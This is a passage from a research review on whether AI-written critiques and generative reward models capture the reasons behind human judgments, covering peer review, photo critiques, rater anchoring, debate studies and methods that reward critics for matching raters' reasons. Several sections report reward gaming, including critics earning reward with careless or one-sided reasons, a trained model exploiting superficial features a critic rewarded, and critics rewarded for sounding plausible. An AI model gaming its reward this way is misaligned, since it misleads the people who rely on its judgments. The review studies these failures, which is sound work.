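Some objections carry less weight by the time of the decision. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025) analyzed public records of reviews, authors' replies and decisions. Papers were much more likely to be accepted when the authors replied promptly and in substance, often despite skeptical first reviews. Better papers may also get better replies, so the replies may not have caused all of the difference. Even so, a model's critique may match a reviewer's initial objection that the authors later answered.

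A model can also reject papers for reasons that people don't share. *LLM-REval* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated several rounds of review and revision, with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewers. Even after repeated revisions, the model gave low scores to some human-written papers that critically discussed topics such as risk or fairness. Human annotators considered those papers valuable.

Most trials at conferences and journals haven't measured whether model critiques identify the flaws that drive human judgments. The AAAI-26 survey asked committee members whether the AI review had changed their evaluation. The answers don't show which objections led to rejections. In an experiment at ICLR 2025, a model gave reviewers feedback on their own reviews, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that this made the reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on. In interim results presented at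 the Peer Review Congress, model reviews of papers submitted to BMJ's medical journals scored 4.00 for constructiveness, compared with 3.00 for human reviews.

None of these studies includes a repair experiment, so they can identify likely decisive flaws but can't confirm them.

### Critiques of photographs

People who judge photographs share fewer standards than reviewers of papers, who agree, for example, that a proof should be correct. Two good critiques of one photograph can therefore differ completely. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani et al., 2026) compares critiques by nine models with the three highest-voted human critiques of each of 1,227 photographs from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback.

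Four model judges compared pairs of critiques, one by a person and one by a model, for 100 of the photographs. Each judge was asked to choose the critique that would be more useful to the photographer, and wasn't told who had written which. The table shows how often each judge chose the model's critique.

| Model that wrote the critique | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 5 as judge |
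|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% |
| **All six** | **88.7%** | **72.2%** | **61.0%** | **51.3%** |

As judges, GPT-4o rated even small models' critiques above human ones, whereas Claude and Gemini rated the small models' critiques below them. The judges agreed much more about the strongest models, and all four rated the critiques by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 above the human ones.

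Length accounts for part of the preference. Human critiques averaged 54 words, while the models wrote 101 to 151 when asked for 50 to 150. When the researchers asked the models for 30 to 60 words, each judge's preference for the models' critiques fell by 6 to 19 percentage points.

Only models judged usefulness in this test. The study's two human annotators instead rated how similar the model's critique was to the human one in substance. Their average rating across 150 pairs was 2.59 on a scale of 1 to 5, between "mostly different" and "half similar." The averages were 2.43 for Qwen2-VL-7B, 2.52 for InternVL3-8B and 2.81 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The model judges also rated most pairs as dissimilar, with averages from 1.81 to 2.57. These judges broadly agreed about what the critiques had in common but disagreed about which was more useful.

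The annotators gave the same rating to only 32% of the pairs and were within one point of each other on 74%. They rated no pairs of human critiques, so we can't tell whether 2.59 is low. Two photographers critiquing the same picture might score no higher.

The study does have a human baseline for its automatic similarity measures, but the baseline mainly shows that one of them is unreliable. When a program compared the general meaning of the critiques, the models' critiques resembled the human ones more closely (0.59 to 0.65) than the human ones resembled each other (0.51). GPT-5.5 scored 0.58 when it had only the photographer's title and description and couldn't see the photograph. Because a model can beat the human baseline without seeing the picture, a high score on this measure doesn't show that the model noticed what people noticed.

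People were also more selective. The table shows how often critiques mentioned four aspects of a photograph.

| Aspect | Human critiques | GPT-5.5's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 48% | 99% |
| Lighting | 23% | 78% |
| Exposure | 11% | 36% |
| Mood | 11% | 64% |

A program counted these mentions by keyword, which exaggerates the difference because people use fewer technical terms. The other models also covered most aspects in most critiques. Asking for shorter critiques reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The models became somewhat more selective when they had to write three critiques of a photograph at once.

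If a viewer dislikes a photograph because the horizon is crooked, a critique that covers composition, lighting, color and mood will probably mention the horizon. But the photographer won't know that the other remarks didn't matter to the viewer. A person who writes two sentences about the horizon gives the photographer a better idea of what to fix first.

The forum's votes show which critiques users liked, but nobody accepts or rejects the photograph, so the votes don't identify a decisive flaw either. Photographs are much easier to repair than papers, though, so researchers could straighten the horizon in one copy, brighten another, and ask different groups of people to rate each version.

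### Why the overlap is low

One explanation for low overlap is that models miss what matters to people. Two findings fit this explanation. A smaller share of Gemma's complaints were about ideas and significance, and GPT-4o did not write more about the weaknesses of bad papers. Neither finding is conclusive, because a model could raise fewer such complaints and still include the one that decided the verdict.

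Another explanation is that models find real flaws that people overlook. Reviewer2's nine additional flaws in the first PRISM paper may be an example. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did the checking for PRISM. When 15 senior researchers repeated part of its work, they agreed with it 78% of the time about whether a flaw was valid. They agreed with it less about how serious the flaws were, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. PRISM is therefore better evidence that many of the models' extra complaints are true than that they are important.

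The overlap could also be low just because papers have many minor flaws and each reviewer mentions a few. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the first PRISM paper:

Estimated number of flaws = (11 × 11) / 2 ≈ 60

The people and Reviewer2 each found 11 flaws, with two in common. If they searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the paper would have about 60 minor flaws, and each side would have found fewer than a fifth of them. That estimate is probably too high, because people and models are good at finding different kinds of flaw, which reduces the overlap. But it shows that two competent critics can agree on very little when a paper has many flaws.

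Human reviewers' comments also overlap little with one another. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and others of papers from Nature-family journals and ICLR. In that study, GPT-4's comments sometimes overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments did. So a model that matches few of one reviewer's points may do no worse than a second human reviewer. But it may match the points that are easiest to notice and miss the decisive one.

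Even the verdict can depend on who reviews the paper. PRISM cites a NeurIPS 2021 experiment suggesting that up to 23% of acceptance decisions could change with different reviewers. Those papers, like the short stories, have no single human verdict for a critique to explain.

Counting the flaws that both models and people raise isn't enough to show whether models miss important flaws or notice ones that people overlook. Researchers could mix the flaws that only people raised with those that only models raised, hide who raised them, and have experts judge each one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, judging separately whether each comment was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. For ReviewCritique, a 2024 dataset, experts labeled the deficient parts of reviews, which tests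 the quality of a comment without requiring it to match anyone else's.

*PaperScorer* (2026) separates the two questions differently. It has a model judge identify the paper's main weakness from the human reviews and the area chair's summary, then score from 1 to 5 how well an AI review identifies that weakness. A review that names only minor weaknesses gets a 2. The judge separately scores the concerns that no human raised, giving the lowest score if there are none or all of them are wrong. An AI review that missed the main weakness but raised new, valid concerns would score low on the first measure and high on the second.

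If experts judged the models' extra flaws to be correct and significant, that would support the view that people overlook them. To test whether those flaws affect verdicts, researchers would need to make two versions of a paper, one correcting a flaw that only the model raised and the other correcting a flaw that only people raised, and send each to new reviewers. If only fixing the human objection raised scores, the model would have missed what mattered to the decision. If fixing the model's objection raised scores, that flaw would have affected reviewers who never mentioned it.

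## Critiques that change the verdict they are meant to explain

Comparing a model's objections with a reviewer's is a fair test only if the reviewer hasn't read the model's first. Many people now read a model's critique before they judge. OpenAI pre-filled its contractors' forms with CriticGPT's comments, and committee members at AAAI-26 could read an AI review of each paper. When their verdict agrees with the critique, the critique may have identified what they already disliked, or it may have caused the dislike.

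### How a critique can create its own evidence

The problem is circular, and it arises in five steps:

1. A critic writes a critique of some work.
2. A rater reads the critique along with the work, before reaching a verdict.
3. The critique draws the rater's attention to certain flaws, which affects the verdict.
4. The rater records the verdict and gives reasons, some of which come from the critique.
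5. A researcher compares the critique with those reasons and treats the overlap as evidence that the critic understands human judgment.

In the refund email example, suppose one colleague plans to send the draft until a critique points out the wrong deadline, and another plans to send it until a critique claims that shop rules forbid refunds on kettles. Both then refuse to send it and give the critique's complaint as their reason. Both critiques would score perfectly for agreement with stated reasons, although the second is false and neither colleague had objected to the draft before reading the critique.

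*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how large this effect can be when people label text. Annotators read quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines and chose the themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without help, people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When they could see GPT-4's labels as suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the page displayed the suggestions.

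GPT-4 also seemed to become much better at the task, although its labels stayed the same. Its average F1 was 0.47 when the researchers scored it against unassisted annotators' labels, and 0.79 when they scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The findings changed too. Unassisted annotators found 4 quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, and annotators with suggestions found 19.

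These were subjective labels rather than critiques. They have no independent right answer, so some annotators may have recognized that a suggestion was better than their own first idea. Expertise doesn't prevent the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators rated a reply in a conversation, then saw the problems GPT-4 had found in it and could revise their rating. Their ratings moved toward GPT-4's, which the paper describes as help. But they could have moved the same way even if GPT-4 had been wrong about the problems.

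### Informing a reader and moving one

A critique informs readers if it makes them better at telling flawed work from sound work. It merely moves them if it changes their verdicts without improving that ability. Suppose a reader judges 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones, first alone and then with critiques:

| Situation | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Correct verdicts | *d*′ | *c* |
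|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 60 | 20 | 140 of 200 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Critiques that move the reader | 80 | 40 | 140 of 200 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Critiques that inform the reader | 80 | 20 | 160 of 200 | 1.68 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give a certain answer:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

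*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of flawed answers the reader rejects, *F* is the share of sound answers the reader rejects, and *z* converts a share to a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher *d*′ means the reader is better at distinguishing flawed answers from sound ones, and a lower *c* means the reader is more willing to reject answers. A researcher who tested only flawed answers couldn't tell the two kinds of critique apart, because rejections would rise from 60 to 80 with both.

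*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses these two measures to study 14 model judges. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average. Explanations written to persuade had no larger effect, lowering it by 12.5 points. The share of wrong answers that judges called "definitely incorrect" fell from 26.9% to less than 19%. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

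### The answers first rated flawless

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless. When a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

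Part of the 18-point difference probably comes from the selection of cases rather than from the critiques. Contractors reviewed only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If CriticGPT tends to flag weaker answers, a second rater would find more problems among them even without seeing the critique. McAleese and colleagues found that they could catch more problems by prioritizing answers whose critiques the reward model had scored highly, which suggests that the choice of answers matters. The 24% is a share of the flagged answers only. If CriticGPT had flagged half of all the answers, it would be 12% of the total.

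Another part is real discovery, since a first rater can easily miss a factual error or a broken step that anyone can confirm once it is pointed out. The rest is persuasion, in which the contractor accepts a false or exaggerated complaint. CriticGPT's critiques are sometimes exaggerated. Its review of the "/safedir" program included a warning that opening a file only for reading "could create unintended vulnerabilities."

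The two groups also answered different questions. Contractors who were given a critique judged whether a particular complaint was serious, while the others rated the answer again.

A better experiment would take only flagged answers, assign them to reviewers at random and ask every reviewer for the same rating. The results in this table are invented.

| What the reviewer sees | Answers rated poorly |
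|---|---|
| The answer alone | 13% |
| The answer and a note that a critic found an unspecified problem | 16% |
| The answer and the full critique | 24% |

With these numbers, selection would explain 7 of the 18 points, because reviewers who saw no critique would already rate 13% of the flagged answers poorly instead of 6%. Another 3 points would come from the warning alone, which might make reviewers more careful or just more suspicious. The content of the critique would explain the remaining 8.

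Those 8 points could still reflect either discovery or persuasion. To separate the two, specialists would have to check whether each reported problem was real and serious, for example by running the code or looking up the facts. The additional poor ratings would count as discovery where the specialists confirmed a problem and as persuasion where they didn't.

Even the real discoveries would not explain the first rater's favorable verdict. They would show that the critiques were helpful, but McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from training data and add new ones. Raters who work alone make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but if they all read the same critic's critiques, they may all make its mistakes.

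### Whether people become more accurate

Debate experiments can distinguish informing people from swaying them, because the researchers know the right answer and decide which answer a model argues for. In an early example, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Models with access to the text argued for one of two answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine.

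People answered correctly 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with two models that argued for opposite answers. Both kinds of argument helped, but people started with almost no information, so they could learn from genuine quotations even when a biased model had chosen them.

A single adviser did much worse when people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. With a single adviser, overall accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. It rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, but fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. On balance, the adviser therefore shifted about as many judgments toward its answer when it was wrong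 as when it was right.

A single adviser changed many judgments without making people more accurate overall. A correct adviser changed 62 of the 83 judgments that had been wrong, and a wrong adviser changed 71 of the 140 that had been right. A debate between two advisers raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found the same pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Part of the gain from debate could be chance, because the questions had two options and a group that started at 41% would move toward 50% by changing answers at random.

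A critique usually resembles the single adviser, since nobody argues the other side, but it can also contain evidence that readers can check for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's output help. They asked people to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and varied how much of an AI fact-checker's work people could see. The main results cover 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

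In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also chose questions that a model was unsure about, including ones about science and about whether someone was being deceptive. They gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help in the three studies that separate cases by whether the AI was right.

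| Study | What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser arguing for an answer | 62% → 84% | 61% → 37% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quoted evidence | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues | The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 71.3% → 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
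| Xu and colleagues | Two likely answers with explanations | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points (not significant) |

Quoted evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more inclined to agree with it, and the resulting gains and losses left no significant improvement overall. The advantage of evidence may be partly an artifact of the scoring, because Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found good evidence and misread it.

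Once practice had made the same pool of raters better at checking facts, evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Showing people opposing arguments made no detectable difference in this study, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the 37.7% that GPT-5-mini achieved alone. They improved mostly by adopting its correct suggestions. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

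Unlike these studies, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gave people a list of flaws. In it, 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems, some from scratch and others starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They reported more issues in total than those who started from scratch, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

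With or without the review, the median developer's final report covered 50% of the planted problems. ChatGPT's reviews had already covered 42% on average, so developers who started from one added few more. They seem to have searched less, and mostly commented on the lines ChatGPT had pointed out. Across all the programs, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who worked alone. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) likewise warns that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors of peer review notice.

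The developers became more inclined to agree with ChatGPT but no better at finding the planted problems. The change in where they looked matters as much as their accuracy for judging whether critiques are faithful. A researcher who compared their final reports with ChatGPT's review would find high agreement, but much of it would be there because the developers had copied the review.

### What makes people prefer an explanation

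Developers also train critics to write critiques that people rate highly. Critics will learn to sound right if that is what people reward. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that style affects which critique people prefer and may make models look better than they are.

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people prefer one model's written reasoning over another's. They used answers, mostly to math and logic questions, that people had already compared. Three language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored a sample. A separate program then predicted people's choices from the scores, and the researchers estimated how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

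Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors. Li and colleagues define plausibility as whether the reasoning seems believable "regardless of truth," so its importance suggests people reward reasoning partly for sounding right. Narrower stylistic features were weaker predictors. Grammar was never among the top five, and conciseness helped in some analyses and hurt in others.

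The evidence for plausibility is weaker than its ranking suggests. Plausibility came first in both datasets when GPT-4o did the scoring, but when the researchers did, it came second in one and outside the top five in the other. Correct reasoning also usually sounds right, so a program that predicts choices can't reliably separate the effects of correctness and plausibility.

The study also concerned answers rather than critiques. A person can check a step in a math problem, but a contractor may have to judge an obscure complaint about a software library mostly by how convincing it sounds. Raters could therefore reward plausibility more in critiques than in answers. Researchers could test this by rewriting critiques in a more or less confident tone, while keeping every complaint the same, and checking whether the ratings change.

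### When a rater needs to be persuaded

A persuasive critique is useful when a flaw is real but hard to see, because a rater who overlooks the flaw will reach the wrong verdict. In the OpenAI experiment with deliberately misleading summaries, raters found the hidden flaw more often when they had a model's critiques. The 62 corrected judgments about COVID-19 also resulted from successful persuasion. If a critique describes a serious error too timidly, the rater may not correct their mistake.

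There is some evidence that persuasion can favor the truth. Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one most likely to convince a judge. In debates, this made model judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more than the side with the wrong one. When judges heard from only a single adviser, it made them less accurate.

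The case for persuasive critiques is therefore strongest when someone argues the other side or when readers can check the evidence. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and the judges knew which quotations were genuine. The researchers expect that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story that supported the wrong answer. A complaint about a program may come with a test that the program fails, but a complaint that a short story lacks tension gives readers much less to check.

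A critique that informs a reader can also change which flaw decides that reader's verdict. The colleague who learns from the critique that the deadline is wrong, and confirms it in the shop's rules, will now send the email only if someone corrects the date. The critique accurately explains this new verdict because it helped cause it. But it doesn't explain why the supervisor, who never checked the deadline, refused to send the draft.

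A developer who wants to train a model to avoid errors that users overlook should collect verdicts from people who have read valid critiques. Verdicts from people who haven't read any are better for learning what users notice on their own.

Correcting the email, however, would not change the verdict of the colleague who believed the false claim about kettles, because the email never broke a rule. To change that verdict, the colleague would have to read the rules.

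## Whether training on human reasons makes critics more faithful

Developers can use raters' written reasons to train critics as well as to test them. They usually train generative reward models on people's choices alone. In 2026, four research groups also rewarded these models for giving reasons that matched raters' comments or another model's explanation of the raters' choices.

### Why correct choices can hide poor critiques

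A critic that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and one that always picks the longer answer may do even better. If training rewards only the choice, both can earn reward without examining the answers. Multiple-choice math questions have the same weakness. Developers often drop such questions from training or turn them into open ones, as Wang and colleagues note in their work on natural language feedback, but they can't do either when the task is to choose between two responses.

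Three of the four groups used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the critic judges the same pair several times and training reinforces the outputs that earn more than the average reward for that pair. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one pair and six pick the right response. Three of those six identified a real error in the other response, and three only praised the bullet points. If a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.75, and all six critiques score 0.25 above it. Training then reinforces the careless critiques as much as the careful ones. If all eight had picked the right response, every reward would equal the average and the critic would learn nothing from the pair.

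Careful critiques still have an advantage if they lead to the right choice more often, but this advantage can be very small. Wang and colleagues, who devised Rationale Consistency, trained critics with and without a reward for reasons, and both kinds received almost the same reward for their choices throughout training.

The critiques got worse when training rewarded only the choice. Rationale Consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 pairs and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing. DeepSeek-R1 labeled the faults in each reason, and one-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of the reasons. Reasons that were only about style or that nobody could check also became more common. For example, a critic might write that "the code has a logical error" without pointing to the line.

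Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a model with 14 billion parameters. Training on choices alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices that came with a failing explanation rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The decline isn't inevitable, since in their 8-billion-parameter model that share fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, though it rose by one or two points on the other two datasets.

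### Four ways to reward reasons

All four methods give a wrong choice zero reward. They differ in the reward for a right choice and the source of the reference reasons.

| Method | Reward for a right choice | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward, by the Rationale Consistency group | Average precision, from 0 to 1 | Raters' comments |
| RM-NLHF, from the work on natural language feedback | 1 + λ if F1 is above 0.5, otherwise 1 | Raters' comments on 36,255 pairs, with predicted rewards for about 128,000 more |
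| R-Align | 1 if the explanation passes, otherwise 0 | Explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro |
| EnGRICH | 1 + λ × 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*) | Checklists learned from raters' comments on 12,000 pairs and extended to 48,000 more |

The number λ sets the size of the bonus. In the EnGRICH formula, *m*, *u* and *e* are again the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect key points. The hybrid reward depends on the order of the critic's reasons:

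Hybrid reward = choice × (1/*n*) × Σ *P*ₖ

Here *choice* is 1 if the critic picked the response people preferred and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of human points. *P*ₖ is the share of the critic's first *k* reasons that match a human point. The sum includes only the positions *k* where the critic's reason matches a human point.

The advertising example shows how the first two rewards differ. Both o3 and o3-mini picked the right response, but o3 matched three of the four human points and o3-mini matched none. If o3's three published reasons were its whole list, every *P*ₖ would be 1 and its hybrid reward would be (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Under RM-NLHF, if all the points count as core arguments, o3's precision is 3/3 and its recall is 3/4, so its F1 is 0.86, which earns the bonus. The table uses a λ of 0.5.

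| Critique | Hybrid reward | RM-NLHF reward |
|---|---|---|
| o3's three reasons, right choice | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Two remarks about style, then o3's three reasons, right choice | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini's reasons, right choice | 0 | 1 |
| o3's three reasons, wrong choice | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the matches come third, fourth and fifth, so the hybrid reward is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4. If the grader counts the style remarks as core arguments, F1 falls to 0.67, which is still enough for the bonus.

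Suppose a group of eight critiques contains three like o3's, three like o3-mini's and two that pick the wrong response. The average hybrid reward is 0.28, so training discourages the critiques like o3-mini's as strongly as the two that pick the wrong response. The average RM-NLHF reward is 0.94, so the critiques like o3-mini's score slightly above average and training encourages them a little.

The stricter rule also withholds reward from some valid criticism. The hybrid reward gives nothing to a critic that picks the right response because of a real flaw that no rater mentioned. R-Align would probably give it nothing either, whereas RM-NLHF and EnGRICH would still give it the basic reward of 1.

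### Extending reasons to pairs without comments

Few datasets include raters' comments, so two of the methods try to learn from a few. RM-NLHF trains a second model to predict the reward a critique would earn. This model has to keep learning alongside the critic because its predictions became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. Adding the bonus only on pairs with comments worked worse than rewarding the choice alone on every pair.

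EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, trains a model on key points that Qwen3.7-Max extracted from raters' comments. The trained model reads the question and both responses and writes a checklist of up to five key points. Another model then grades the critique against the checklist.

When all eight of the critic's attempts pick the wrong response, the critic also uses the marks to rewrite one of them. It sees the key points and the marks for that attempt, but not which response people preferred. If the new version picks the right response, it replaces the old one, so the group contains one success that the critic can learn from.

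The checklist writer keeps learning during training. On pairs with comments, its reward depends on whether its checklist ranks critiques the way a checklist made from the human comments would. On the other 48,000 pairs, the checklist only has to give higher scores to critiques that picked the right response. A key point can therefore be rewarded for helping to separate right choices from wrong ones, even if no rater would have given it as a reason.

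### Better matches, but still low ones

Critics trained with the hybrid reward gave more of the raters' reasons. Rationale Consistency on HelpSteer3 pairs rose from 0.251 to 0.372, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. But the improvement barely carried over to creative writing judged by different annotators, where the score rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. Training on choices alone lowered that score to 0.168, so the reward for reasons mostly prevented a decline in creative writing.

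R-Align reduced the share of failing explanations in the 14-billion-parameter model from 40.0% to 29.2% on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the explanations used in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to reason the way Gemini does. For most of the training data, Gemini had no human comments and wrote explanations to fit the label. Its instructions were to justify the preferred response, citing minor factors such as tone or brevity if it found no material difference.

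Li and colleagues tested EnGRICH on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, and removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. This table gives the results for Gemma. "Match with human points" is the F1 between the critic's claims and a checklist made from raters' comments. "Mismatched" is the share of correct choices whose core arguments didn't match the raters'.

| Version of EnGRICH | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Match with human points | Mismatched |
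|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| No bonus for key points | 68.2% | 15.0% | 25.8% |
| No guided revision | 69.3% | 18.2% | 19.9% |
| Checklist writer stops learning early | 66.7% | 16.4% | 23.0% |
| Key points used only on pairs with comments | 67.4% | 17.4% | 22.1% |

Removing the bonus hurt the critiques most, but accuracy fell most when the checklist writer stopped learning after its initial training on raters' comments. This version scored 66.7%, no better than the 67.4% of a critic trained on choices alone. For Gemma, checklists based only on the initial human comments did not improve the choices. The checklist writer also had to learn from the labels, and from further comparison with the comments, as training went on.

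Even with the full method, the match with human points was only 19.4% for Gemma and 18.2% for Qwen, after excluding pairs that any of the compared critics got wrong. These figures are compatible with a mismatch rate of 17.1% because the two measures set very different standards. The match score counts every claim in the critique, including vague praise, and penalizes each one that matches nothing. The mismatch rate counts a critique as a mismatch only if it doesn't agree enough with the raters on core arguments. A critique can therefore share the raters' main argument and still have a low match score.

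### Effects on the critic's choices

Each group found that its method improved accuracy over training on choices alone, though in one case by very little.

| Method and critic | Benchmarks averaged | Choice only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward, Qwen3-14B | 2 | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Hybrid reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| RM-NLHF, 7 billion parameters | 7 | 61.6% | 63.4% |
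| R-Align, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| R-Align, 14 billion parameters | 3 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| EnGRICH, Qwen3-4B | 7 | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| EnGRICH, Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 67.4% | 70.3% |

The RM-NLHF paper gives its own average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Using the lower figure reduces the improvement from 3.2 points to 1.9.

The gains from the first two methods also didn't hold up when Li and colleagues used each to train the same two small models. The hybrid reward gave average accuracies of 65.9% for Qwen and 66.6% for Gemma, and RM-NLHF gave 66.3% and 67.2%. These results are close to those from training on choices alone, and slightly worse for Gemma. The comparison puts the hybrid reward at a disadvantage, because it needs human comments and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs, while RM-NLHF could use them all. The original version of RM-NLHF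 used larger critics and far more data, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers may also put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own.

### Effects on models trained with these critics

Critics' choices are used to train other models, so a poor critic can do harm that you can't detect from its accuracy. Lai and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with each of two critics, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which picked the preferred response about equally often. The critic's rewards kept rising in both cases, but on independent tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

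RRM-32B had also given far more failing explanations, which suggests that the copy learned to exploit whatever superficial features the critic rewarded. The critics differ in size and training as well, so we can't conclude from the experiment that poor reasoning caused the collapse.

Lai and colleagues then compared several critics to see how well a critic's benchmark score predicted the average performance of the model trained with it. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for the share of pairs on which both the choice and the explanation were right. Much of this gap seems to come from one critic, RRM-32B. For the six others, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the combined measure. With so few critics, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

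Those six critics allow a more controlled comparison, because each size comes in three versions that differ only in their training. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tests after training with each critic. Before that training, it averaged 53.9.

| Critic's training | 8-billion-parameter critic | 14-billion-parameter critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Choice only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
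| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The model trained with the smaller critic did slightly worse when that critic had been trained on choices alone than when it had been left untrained. R-Align did better on average, but not on every test. With the smaller R-Align critic, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

The other groups also report gains. One test used Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A model trained with the hybrid-reward critic scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with a choice-only critic. On the other prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error ranges.

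For RM-NLHF, four model judges compared answers from two such models on the same benchmark. The model trained with the RM-NLHF critic won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%. The margin ranged from 23.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to 5.5 with Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The winning model's answers were shorter, so a preference for long answers can't explain the result.

In tests by Li and colleagues, EnGRICH raised a small model's creative-writing score on Arena-Hard-v2 from 15.2% to 21.4%. A critic trained on choices alone raised it to 19.2%. The hybrid reward and RM-NLHF raised it to 18.9% and 19.7%, again close to the choice-only result.

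### Ways the rewards failed

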